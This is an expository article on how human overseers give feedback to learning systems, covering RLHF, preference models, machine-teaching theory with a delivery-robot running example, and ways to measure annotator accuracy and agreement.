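# Training human overseers to give more informative feedback to learning systems

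## Learning from people, and what makes their feedback informative

Many machine-learning systems learn part of their behaviour from people. A person labels photographs, steers a car while a program records the steering, rates a robot's attempt at a task, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to fit this feedback. An *overseer*, or *teacher*, is a person whose feedback trains a learning system. An *annotator* is paid to give this feedback, usually by labelling, rating or comparing many items. The *learner* is the algorithm or model that the feedback changes.

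The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and developers then train the model to produce the sort they preferred. It helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised in September 2026) treats preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a language model's initial training, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. AI models now supply a growing share of the comparisons that people used to make, and much of the remaining human work goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do.

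Human feedback is often noisy or poorly targeted, and most researchers working on this problem have tried to build learners that cope with it. Fewer have studied whether people can get better at teaching.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a courtyard from a gate to an office door. The straight line crosses a lawn, and a paved path goes round it. The owner wants the parcels delivered to the door, the wheels kept off the grass and, other things being equal, a short trip. These wishes amount to a *reward function*, a rule that scores any route by giving points for reaching the door and subtracting a penalty for each metre of grass and a small penalty for each metre travelled. The owner has never written the rule down and might struggle to, so the robot has to estimate it from what the owner does.

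The robot drives and the owner reacts. The algorithm then revises its estimate of the reward function or, in some designs, the behaviour itself. The robot drives differently, and the owner reacts again. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), ran this loop as three simultaneous processes. A simulated robot or game-player practised using the current reward estimate. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better. A neural network refitted the reward estimate to all the choices so far. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. After 700 comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks, the learner performed nearly as well as one given the true reward function.

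The algorithm receives only a click, a shove or a recorded route from the robot's owner, so its designer has to assume beforehand what that feedback is evidence of. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings. A demonstrated route is a choice among all the routes the owner could have driven, and switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it where it is and letting it continue. The designer often can't see the set of options and has to guess it. If the guess is wrong, the learner can draw a false conclusion even from faultless feedback.

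### Five forms of feedback

The owner of the delivery robot could begin with *labelled examples*, marking each patch in photographs of the courtyard as grass or paving. The robot learns from these to recognise a lawn, but not that the owner wants to protect it.

In a *demonstration*, the owner steers the robot along the path by remote control. The learner may copy the steering, or it may infer which reward function would make that route the best one, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a *correction*, the owner responds to something the robot did by changing it, for example by pushing the robot back onto the paving when it sets off across the grass. *Evaluative feedback* rates what the robot did, such as with a "good" or "bad" button or a mark out of ten. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish the last two by their content, since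 a correction supplies the right action as well as marking the robot's action as wrong, which is all that criticism does.

In a *preference comparison*, the owner watches two recorded trips and picks the better one. This demands little of the owner, who can tell a good trip from a poor one even if they steer badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the same reason for using comparisons with language models, explaining that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

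People suggest several of these forms without prompting. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included evaluating, correcting and demonstrating, but also sharing information, such as a map of the room, and deliberately holding back. None of the categories was comparing two attempts, perhaps because participants saw one robot at a time and had no pair to choose from. Participants only described what they would do, and no robot learned from their answers.

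### Learning a reward function from comparisons

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of routes A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the robot's current estimate gives the paved route 3 points and the lawn shortcut 1. The difference is 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88, so the model predicts that the owner will pick the paved route about 88 times in 100. To learn the scores, the algorithm collects the owner's real choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. If the owner picked the paved route only half the time, the fitted scores would be equal.

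The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88, so comparisons can show that one route is better than another, but not that either is good. The formula also allows for mistakes, which become less likely as the gap widens. But people make mistakes on easy pairs too, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps the prediction from exceeding 0.95, however wide the gap.

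The designer also makes a choice in defining r. Most systems score a clip by the total reward collected in it, while some score it by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. People do not necessarily judge by the rule the designer picked.

### What makes feedback informative

Feedback is *informative* to the extent that it moves a particular learner toward the goal its overseer intends. Published definitions are similar but leave out the intended goal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines informativeness as the amount of information feedback provides about how to update the model, and classes redundant or irrelevant feedback as uninformative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a geometric approach, in which each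 piece of feedback rules out some reward functions and a smaller remaining set means less ambiguity. Neither measure accounts for whether feedback moves the learner toward the intended goal. The definition here includes that goal because a mistaken comparison can rule out the true reward function while eliminating as many candidates as a sound comparison would.

Feedback can be correct without helping the robot learn what its owner wants. Suppose the robot's estimate is evenly split between two candidates, an owner who protects the lawn and an owner who cares only about speed. The path scores 2 points higher than the shortcut for the lawn-protecting owner and 1 point lower for the speed-only owner. If the real owner compares the two and picks the path, that choice had a probability of 0.88 under the lawn-protecting candidate and 0.27 under the speed-only one, so by Bayes' rule the probability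 of the lawn-protecting candidate rises from 50% to about 77%. If the owner instead compares the path with the same path plus a pointless loop round the flagpole, which lowers the score by 2 points under either candidate, the owner correctly rejects the loop. That choice had a probability of 0.88 under both candidates, so the estimate stays at 50%.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate a partial version of this with a robot that can drive over a rug or around it. If a person chooses the route around the rug, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour driving on it. But both routes end at the goal, so the choice gives no evidence that reaching the goal matters. A demonstration does give that evidence, because the person could have driven routes that never reach the goal.

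Whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on how much feedback the person gives. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback of each form, demonstrations left the smallest set of candidate reward functions, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were more informative, because they can rank routes that no sensible teacher would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues found a similar order when an algorithm chose which form to request. It requested demonstrations early and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Both analyses assume that people choose as the learner's model predicts, so they show how informative each form could be but leave open how informative it is in practice.

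Feedback that helps one learner can mislead another, and praise is the standard example. Suppose the owner presses "good" the first three times the robot takes the path, then stops because the path has become routine. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two algorithms that would treat this differently. COACH treats praise as relative to the robot's current behaviour, so the robot has no reason to change course when the praise stops. TAMER treats praise as a fixed value of the action. In a simplified learner of this second kind, which counts silence as zero, ten trips along the path, three of them praised, average 0.3. A clumsy detour, tried twice and praised both times for at least avoiding the grass, averages 1, so the robot goes back to the detour.

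The fading praise is plausible. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, reported experiments in which the learner's current behaviour influenced the numbers people gave it. However, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally, and they had to modify it to prove that it converges under all three feedback schemes they examined.

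### What a skilled overseer does

The most obvious skill is *judging correctly*, but its importance depends on how much feedback a person gives. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports simulations of good-or-bad feedback with different error rates. Feedback that is wrong half the time carries no information, but at the lower error rates tested, the learner still converged in both test tasks. The simulations gave feedback at every step, so errors could average out. An owner who gives ten verdicts in total can't rely on that.

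*Choosing what to show* is a separate ability. If an owner demonstrates only in a courtyard where the path is also the shortest route, the robot cannot tell whether the owner dislikes grass or long trips. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) describes a puzzle game in which people taught a virtual robot by laying out tokens. One teacher knew the right rule, "different shapes and colors", but put down three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learned only the rule about colours. A mathematical theory built around a quantity called the teaching dimension addresses how few well-chosen examples could be enough.

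An overseer also needs to know what the learner has already learned and what it can learn, because these determine which feedback is well chosen. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) distinguishes learners that start with different beliefs than the teacher assumes, learners that lack a feature of the task, and learners that fail to generalize from one group of situations to another. If a robot's camera can't distinguish grass from green paving, more demonstrations won't help. A teacher who notices this can at least stop giving them, and signals from the learner about what it has learned make the problem easier to notice.

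*Conformance* means giving feedback in the form the learner assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe that a preference model that describes people badly risks producing a bad estimate of their reward function, so they try to get people to express preferences in a way that fits the model better. This changes how the owner turns wishes into clicks, but not the wishes themselves. With the fixed-value learner above, for example, a conforming owner would keep praising the path long after it had become dull.

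The remaining skill is *staying consistent*. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, had 90 online workers rate 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without announcing it. Workers with two buttons, good and bad, repeated their verdict 76.3% of the time. Workers with a scale from 0 to 10 repeated the exact number 25.2% of the time and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Random answers would match about 50% of the time on two buttons and 9% of the time on the scale, so neither group was guessing. But even on this easy task, people contradicted themselves on roughly a quarter of good-or-bad judgements. Consistency is convenient to measure because it requires no answer key, but without one, the measure cannot identify a person who makes the same mistake every time.

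### Training people, and the alternatives to it

Training the overseer is one of several remedies for poor feedback. In the earlier example of the owner who gradually stops praising the robot, the company could find a more diligent owner (*selection*), have the remote control prompt the owner with "Was that trip good?" after every delivery (*interface*), or replace the fixed-value learner with one that treats praise as relative (*algorithm*). *Training* would mean explaining to the owner how the robot treats silence and letting the owner practise.

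The remedies draw on the same budget, and researchers have tried several of them on closely related problems. Instead of training their raters, Yu and colleagues wrote a filter that rescales each person's scores, and a robot then learned better from the 0-to-10 scale than from the two buttons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one experiment and only reworded the question in another. Metz and colleagues think instruction could help because the best way to teach a machine can differ substantially from the best way to teach a human, so experience explaining things to other people may be poor preparation.

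Training, unlike the alternatives, should have a lasting effect. A prompt on the remote control works only while it is there, but a trained owner should still teach well once the help is gone (*retention*), and ideally with a different robot or a different task (*transfer*). Many studies test neither, which makes it hard to distinguish training from plain instruction. In one of the simulated tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, a four-legged robot learned more from human comparisons than from artificial ones computed from the true reward function. They attribute this to having asked the contractors who made the comparisons to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The human result comes from a single run, but if the explanation holds, one line of instructions made the feedback more useful to the learner than error-free answers were. The experiment was not designed to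 test whether the contractors had acquired any skill they could use elsewhere.

The effects of selection are even easier to mistake for the effects of training. A company that teaches its annotators, tests them and dismisses those who fail will see the average quality of its labels rise even if the teaching did nothing. To separate the two effects, a study has to measure the same people before and after training, or assign people to training at random and include everyone it assigned in the analysis.

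## Theory: how few examples a perfect teacher needs

Training overseers is worthwhile only if their current feedback falls well short of the best they could give. A branch of mathematics called *machine teaching* studies what the best feedback would be. Whereas machine learning looks for a model that fits the training data, machine teaching starts with the model the teacher wants and looks for the smallest set of data that will lead a particular learner to it. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) compare this to sending a coded message, where the teacher encodes the model as a set of examples and the learning algorithm decodes it.

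Many teachers who already have the model still need to teach it through examples because, like the delivery robot's owner, they can't write down what they want. Zhu and colleagues mention someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages and can point to perfect examples but couldn't write the program.

### Finding a boundary on a line

Suppose the robot has to learn where the paving stops and the lawn starts along a straight strip ten metres long. The strip is marked with 1,000 points, one per centimetre. The owner knows that points 1 to 617 are paving and the rest are grass.

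If the owner labels points picked at random, a gap remains between the last point known to be paving and the first known to be grass. With n labels the gap is roughly one nth of the strip, so narrowing it to a single point takes around 1,000 labels. An *active learner* chooses its own questions. It asks about point 500, gets the answer "paving", discards the first half and asks about point 750. Each answer halves the number of points left, so ten questions are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. A teacher who chooses the examples needs only two, point 617 labelled "paving" and point 618 labelled "grass".

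On a strip with a million points, random labelling would take about a million labels and the active learner about 20 questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples. This is the standard illustration of how many labels good teaching can save, but most of the saving, from a million labels to 20, comes from a better algorithm and requires nothing new from the person labelling. Only the reduction from 20 to two depends on that person's skill as a teacher.

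A machine could help teach that skill even if it can't locate the boundary, because it can still describe a good pair of examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it could use a made-up case, telling the teacher that for a boundary at 0.3 the right examples would be at 0.29 and 0.31.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of counting into a general measure. A *concept* is a rule that sorts every possible item into "yes" or "no", and a *concept class* is the set of all rules the learner considers possible. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the hardest concept in the class needs, even when the teacher chooses them perfectly:

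TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c)

A perfect teacher needs two examples to teach the boundary on the strip. The teacher doesn't have to know the learner's algorithm, only that the learner never settles on a rule that contradicts an example. Goldman and Kearns set this condition to prevent cheating. Otherwise, teacher and learner could number all the items and concepts beforehand, and the teacher could show item 12 to mean "concept 12".

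*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) gives a richer example, using cartoon faces with 16 features that each have two possible forms. A face counts as angry if the outer ends of its brows are raised and its mouth turns down, and the other 14 features don't matter. The learner knows at the start that the rule is a *conjunction*, a list of features that must all take particular forms, but not which features are on the list. Each feature could be required in one form, required in the other or left off, so there are 3^16 possible rules, or about 43 million, but four faces are enough to single out the right rule.

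| Face shown | Label | Rules it eliminates | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any angry face | angry | All rules requiring a form that this face lacks | 65,536 |
| Same brows and mouth, other 14 features reversed | angry | All rules requiring any of those 14 features | 4 |
| Second face with the brows reversed | not angry | The two rules that ignore the brows | 2 |
| Second face with the mouth reversed | not angry | The rule that requires only the brows | 1 |

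Goldman and Kearns proved that a conjunction with r relevant features out of n needs exactly min(n + 1, r + 2) examples, which is four here. Two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature show that those features don't matter, and one negative example for each relevant feature shows that it is required. If all n features are relevant, there are none to reverse, so the teacher can skip the second positive example and the total is n + 1.

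A teacher needs at least one negative example for each relevant feature. If the teacher shows fewer, then for each negative example we can pick one relevant feature that the face has in the wrong form, and write a rule that requires only the features picked. That rule fits every example but leaves out at least one relevant feature, so the learner can't exclude it. The hardest conjunctions over 16 features need 17 examples, so the teaching dimension of the class is 17.

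A careless teacher would change too few irrelevant features in the second face. If the teacher reverses only five of the 14, 2,048 rules remain possible instead of four, although both labels are correct. The whole procedure fits in a few lines, which Cakmak and Thomaz gave to people as written instructions.

But some simple classes are very hard to teach. Suppose that at most one of the courtyard's 1,000 paving slabs is loose. If slab 417 is loose, one example teaches this. If none is loose, the owner has to show the robot all 1,000 slabs, because each sound slab rules out only the possibility that it is the loose one. Goldman and Kearns used a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be just one less than the number of concepts. They also proved that in such extreme cases there is always a single concept, here "none is loose", whose removal brings the dimension down to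 one.

A different assumption about the learner can achieve the same thing. In *preference-based teaching*, the learner ranks the concepts in advance and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. (These preferences are unrelated to people's comparisons of two answers.) *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) defines this so that the examples for a concept don't have to rule out concepts that rank below it. If the robot presumes that slabs are sound, teaching it that none is loose takes no examples, and teaching it about a loose slab still takes one. But the owner benefits only if they know about the presumption, because otherwise they will go on showing the robot sound slabs.

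### The general problem and why it is hard

Real learners are rarely as tidy as these, and they don't have to learn the target exactly. Zhu and colleagues therefore state the teacher's task as a two-level optimisation:

choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂)

subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(D) and TeachingCost(D) ≤ B

D is the set of examples, θ̂ is the model the learner learns from D, and the teaching risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wants. The cost can be the number of examples or the effort they take, and B is the budget. The problem has two levels because the learner's optimisation is nested inside the teacher's. The teacher can instead fix the acceptable risk and minimise the cost. The teaching dimension is the special case of this version where the risk is zero and each example has a cost of one.

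In principle, the teacher could try every possible D and see what the learner infers from it. But there are 65,536 faces, and about 770 quadrillion ways to choose four of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the *set cover* problem. Each example covers the wrong concepts it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover every wrong concept. Set cover is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

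A teacher can approximate the smallest set of examples by repeatedly picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong concepts. The resulting set exceeds the minimum size by at most a logarithmic factor. A computer can do this for concept classes of moderate size, but Cakmak and Thomaz don't consider the method usable as advice for people, because a person would have to simulate the learner and rank every possible example at each step. The structure of conjunctions provides a shortcut, but many practical learning problems have no known shortcut.

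### Choosing demonstrations

The same reasoning applies when the overseer demonstrates a task and the learner infers a reward function. Suppose the robot's owner dislikes each metre of travel by an amount t and each metre of grass crossed by an additional amount g. From the main gate, the robot can cross 20 metres of lawn or take 30 metres of path. If the owner demonstrates the path, the learner can conclude that 30t is no more than 20t + 20g, so g is at least half of t. From a side gate, the lawn route is 20 metres and the path is 60. The owner still takes the path, so g must be at least 2t, which makes the first demonstration redundant. From a third gate, the path is 200 metres, and the owner crosses 20 metres of lawn instead, so g is at most 9t. The second and third demonstrations bound the owner's dislike of grass from below and above, just as points 617 and 618 bracket the edge of the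 lawn.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that finds such demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so every demonstrated move yields inequalities like those above. Many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, and the learner needs only one for which the teacher's behaviour is best. The algorithm lists all the inequalities that define these sets and removes the redundant ones. It then generates a demonstration from every possible starting point and repeatedly selects the one that covers the most remaining inequalities. Their smallest example is a grid of six cells with one grey cell to avoid. A demonstration from one starting cell is consistent with grey and white cells being equally bad. One demonstration from the top right corner covers all the inequalities, because avoiding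 the grey cell from there means taking a longer route.

On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the algorithm selected 17 moves on average, and a learner that saw only those moves chose wrongly in 0.7% of cells. An older method, which estimated how much uncertainty remained and stopped when it could find no further reduction, selected about eight moves, and the learner chose wrongly in 19% of cells. It also took nearly three hours, compared with a second for the new algorithm. The guarantee that Brown and Niekum prove for their algorithm requires error-free demonstrations.

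Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. If every path in the courtyard were short, for example, the owner would never have a reason to cross the lawn, and no demonstration could put an upper limit on g. Their algorithm first picks environments that complement each other and then picks the feedback to give in each. In simulations, learners taught this way came closer to the best possible behaviour in new environments than learners that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly. An owner could apply this without any mathematics by demonstrating in several courtyards.

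All this assumes that the learner perceives the features that matter to the teacher. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that when it doesn't, a perfect demonstration can be a poor choice. Their example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to be there as often as the teacher was. The best behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step. But to this learner, alternating between the two cells at the left-hand end looks the same, and that earns −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the demonstration earns only 0.25 per step, but the worst the learner can do in imitating it is −0.25. A teacher who knows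 what the learner can't detect and wants to avoid the worst outcomes should therefore demonstrate suboptimal behaviour.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the *teaching risk*, which is the extent to which the true reward depends on things the learner can't perceive. It runs from 0 to 1, and in the five-cell example it is 1. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it can perceive, their true rewards differ by at most the teaching risk multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment. The bound is conservative, and simulated learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high. To lower the risk, the teacher has to give the learner a new feature, for example by installing another sensor.

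### Answering the learner's questions

Many overseers don't choose the examples and only respond to those the learner presents. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) show in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* that answering truthfully every time is not always the best policy when only a few questions remain.

In one example, the learner is looking for the best of ten options in a row. It tries one option at a time, and the teacher answers "yes" or "no". The options near the left end are fairly good, those near the right end are better, and those in between are poor. The learner starts with option 6, for which a truthful teacher would say "yes" only 6% of the time. A teacher who looks one step ahead says "yes", because that answer makes the learner more likely to try options near the better end next. The learner now has a false record of option 6, but it reaches the good options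 sooner. A truthful teacher would also get it there with enough questions, so the advantage is limited to short interactions.

Peltola and colleagues then simulated a search for a target word among 100 words. Teachers who planned ahead in this way did better than truthful ones, even with a learner that treated every answer as truthful. The results improved further when the learner treated the answers as coming from a teacher who planned. But when the teacher only answered truthfully, that learner did much worse than an ordinary one. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher avoided most of this loss.

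They also tried their learners on ten university students and researchers, who answered up to 15 questions for each of 20 target words. The participants got better results with the learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher than with the one that took answers at face value, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The same people taught both learners, so the improvement came from the algorithm. The experiment didn't test whether people can learn to plan their answers. Encouraging them to try is risky, because an overseer who mispredicts the learner's next question has given it a wrong answer with no benefit.

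### Teaching with imperfect knowledge

The perfect teacher knows the goal, the learner's algorithm and what the learner currently believes. Zhu and colleagues give a small example of what happens when the teacher has the algorithm slightly wrong. A learner estimates the slope θ of a line y = θx by ridge regression, a method that deliberately pulls its estimates toward zero. From one example (x, y) it learns

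θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The teacher wants to teach a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1. The honest example (1, 1) would teach a slope of only 1/2, so the teacher exaggerates and shows (1, 2), from which such a learner gets exactly 1. If λ is really 2, the learner ends up with 2/3.

That is still better than the 1/3 it would have learned from the honest example. But if λ is really 0, the exaggerated example teaches a slope of 2, while the honest one would have taught the correct slope. So when a teacher misjudges the learner, adapting to it can help or hurt, depending on the direction of the error.

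Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, prove more general results. Their learner gives each candidate rule a score and cuts the score whenever an example contradicts the rule. The starting scores represent the learner's prior beliefs, and a teacher who misjudges them does only limited damage. For example, if the teacher's estimates are off by up to 50% in either direction, the learner's final error is at most three times the error the teacher was aiming for.

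Mistakes about how fast the learner learns are far more dangerous. Devidze and colleagues show that for a mistake of any given size, there are tasks on which the learner's final error is at least one half, no better than guessing. Suppose each contradiction halves a wrong rule's score, but the teacher believes it removes 90%. The teacher stops after three contradictions, expecting the score to have fallen to a thousandth of its original value. An eighth is left, and reaching a thousandth would take ten contradictions. If there are many wrong rules, their remaining scores can together outweigh the right rule's score. A teacher who underestimates the learner's speed wastes effort on examples the learner no longer needs.

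In their simulations most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time, so Devidze and colleagues recommend watching the learner's actual progress. Human overseers could do the same by testing the learner before they stop. The simulations used 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 candidate rules, and teaching held up well against the other kinds of imperfect knowledge the team tried. (The task comes from work in which the algorithm is the teacher and the learners are people who need to identify species.)

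A teacher may also know the labels of only a random sample of items, a case Devidze and colleagues study. With a large enough sample, this teacher can still keep the learner's error low but may need many more examples, since the most useful items may be missing from the sample. In one constructed case, two items close to the boundary are enough, but a teacher without them needs six. These results don't cover an overseer who is systematically wrong about the goal itself, and who could teach the wrong thing with very few examples.

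More recent work tries to give the teacher the missing knowledge. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a robot that is learning a person's preferences also acts as a machine teacher for that person. It selects the statement about its own beliefs that will most efficiently correct the person's understanding of the robot. It can do this without knowing the true reward function because it teaches only its own current beliefs.

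### How much room there is for training

A better teacher could help most in tasks where informative examples are rare and hard for the learner to find by asking. If all 16 features of a cartoon face mattered, only one face in 65,536 would count as angry, and an active learner might have to ask about tens of thousands of faces before finding it. A teacher could show that face first and need only 17 examples in all. In other tasks, a teacher can add little to a good algorithm. Brown and Niekum compared three active learners with their optimal demonstrations on 100 random grids, and the best learner's questions were nearly as informative as the demonstrations. Training a person to choose demonstrations for that learner would therefore have gained very little.

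These comparisons set an upper limit on the value of choosing examples well, because the teacher in them is a computer that has been given the answer. The theory doesn't predict how close people come to that limit without help, or how much closer they would come with practice, but it suggests which lessons might be worth teaching. People can remember "change everything that doesn't matter", "show a near miss" and "check what the learner does before you stop", but no one could carry out a general search for the best teaching set. Annotators who compare pairs of answers selected by someone else can't use the first two lessons, so any gain from training them has to come mostly from better judgements.

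## How a teacher's skill can be measured

A company that trains its annotators needs a way to tell whether their feedback has improved. Metz and colleagues list seven qualities of good feedback. Four of them, such as how much effort the feedback takes, concern the person and the interface. The other three concern the learner: precision (a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again), unbiasedness (the errors aren't consistently in one direction) and informativeness. No common measure captures all three, and most leave out informativeness.

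### Items with known answers

The simplest way to measure a teacher's skill is to mix items with known answers into the ordinary work and count how many the teacher gets right. A short test gives only a rough score. Someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%, so 100 items can't reliably show that a course raised a person's accuracy from 78% to 84%.

A high score doesn't always require skill. If 95 of 100 courtyard patches are paving, an annotator who marks everything as paving scores 95% without recognising any grass. Test items also tend to be easy, because nobody disputes the answers to easy items. Some questions have no answer key at all. For example, only the owner knows how much they mind the robot crossing the lawn.

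### Agreement between annotators

Without an answer key, researchers usually check whether annotators agree. Two people who guess will sometimes match, so the standard measures subtract the agreement expected by chance. For two annotators, Cohen's *kappa* is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of items on which they gave the same label and P_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle many annotators, missing answers and rating scales. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, stresses that these numbers show whether annotators are consistent, but not whether they are measuring the right thing.

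Suppose two annotators label 100 patches, half of them grass and half paving, and moss covers 20 of the paving patches. Both annotators mistake the moss for grass. On the other 80 patches, each makes one mistake in each direction, and they never mislabel the same patch. Each therefore labels 70 patches grass and 30 paving. They agree on 96 patches and would be expected to agree on 58 by chance, so kappa is 0.38/0.42, or about 0.90. Yet each is right on only 78 patches. A third annotator who labels every patch correctly has a kappa of only 0.56 with either of them, and so would appear to be the least skilled of the three.

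Good annotators can also have a low kappa. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of patches. If half the patches are grass, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are grass, it falls to 0.25, although their skill hasn't changed. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) concludes that high chance-adjusted agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

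The type of disagreement between annotators matters more to a learning system than the amount. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to varying degrees and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. The network largely ignored random errors, and its true accuracy was higher than its score on the corrupted test labels. But when the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to do the same. Because the test labels contained the same bias, the network's score could exceed its true accuracy, in some cases even when kappa was above 0.8, a common threshold for trustworthy data.

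A rise in agreement among overseers after a training course is weak evidence that the course worked, because agreement would also rise if the course taught everyone the same mistake, such as counting moss as grass.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeat consistency can be measured with only one person, but most of the widely used datasets for preference training never have the same person rate an answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines a dataset that does, and reports that one annotator rated the same neutral chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

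In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This limits how accurate they could have been, where accuracy is how often they pick the answer they would settle on after careful thought. A person who is right with probability p, and whose errors are independent from one session to the next, repeats a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so these people could have been right at most about 80% of the time. The 68% figure doesn't set a minimum for their accuracy, because repeating a mistake also counts as consistent.

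People may also remember their earlier answers, or always click the option on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a design that guards against both by leaving a long delay before each repeat and reversing the order of the two options. Ratings on a five-point scale changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) combines repeat consistency with agreement between people. Annotators who disagree with each other but are each stable probably hold different views, while annotators who also contradict themselves may be facing an ambiguous or difficult item. Training might help the second group, but in the first it could replace one person's opinion with another's. Annotators who always mistake the moss on the slabs for grass are stable and agree with each other, so the scheme still classes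 their labels as good quality.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

It is possible to estimate each person's accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose three annotators label the same patches, their errors are independent, and each is as likely to mislabel grass as paving. Convert each person's accuracy p into a score c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two of them agree on a share A of the patches, then

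2A − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patches, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second annotator and 70% for the third. With only two annotators, there would be one equation and two unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three annotators are enough even when error rates differ between categories, provided that each does better than guessing and their errors are independent given the true answer.

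Dawid and Skene developed the general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for medical records, where the patient's true condition might never be known. The method starts with a guess at every answer, such as the majority vote. It treats these guesses as correct and estimates how often each person mistakes each category for each of the others. It then uses these error rates, and how common each category is, to recalculate the probability of every answer. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

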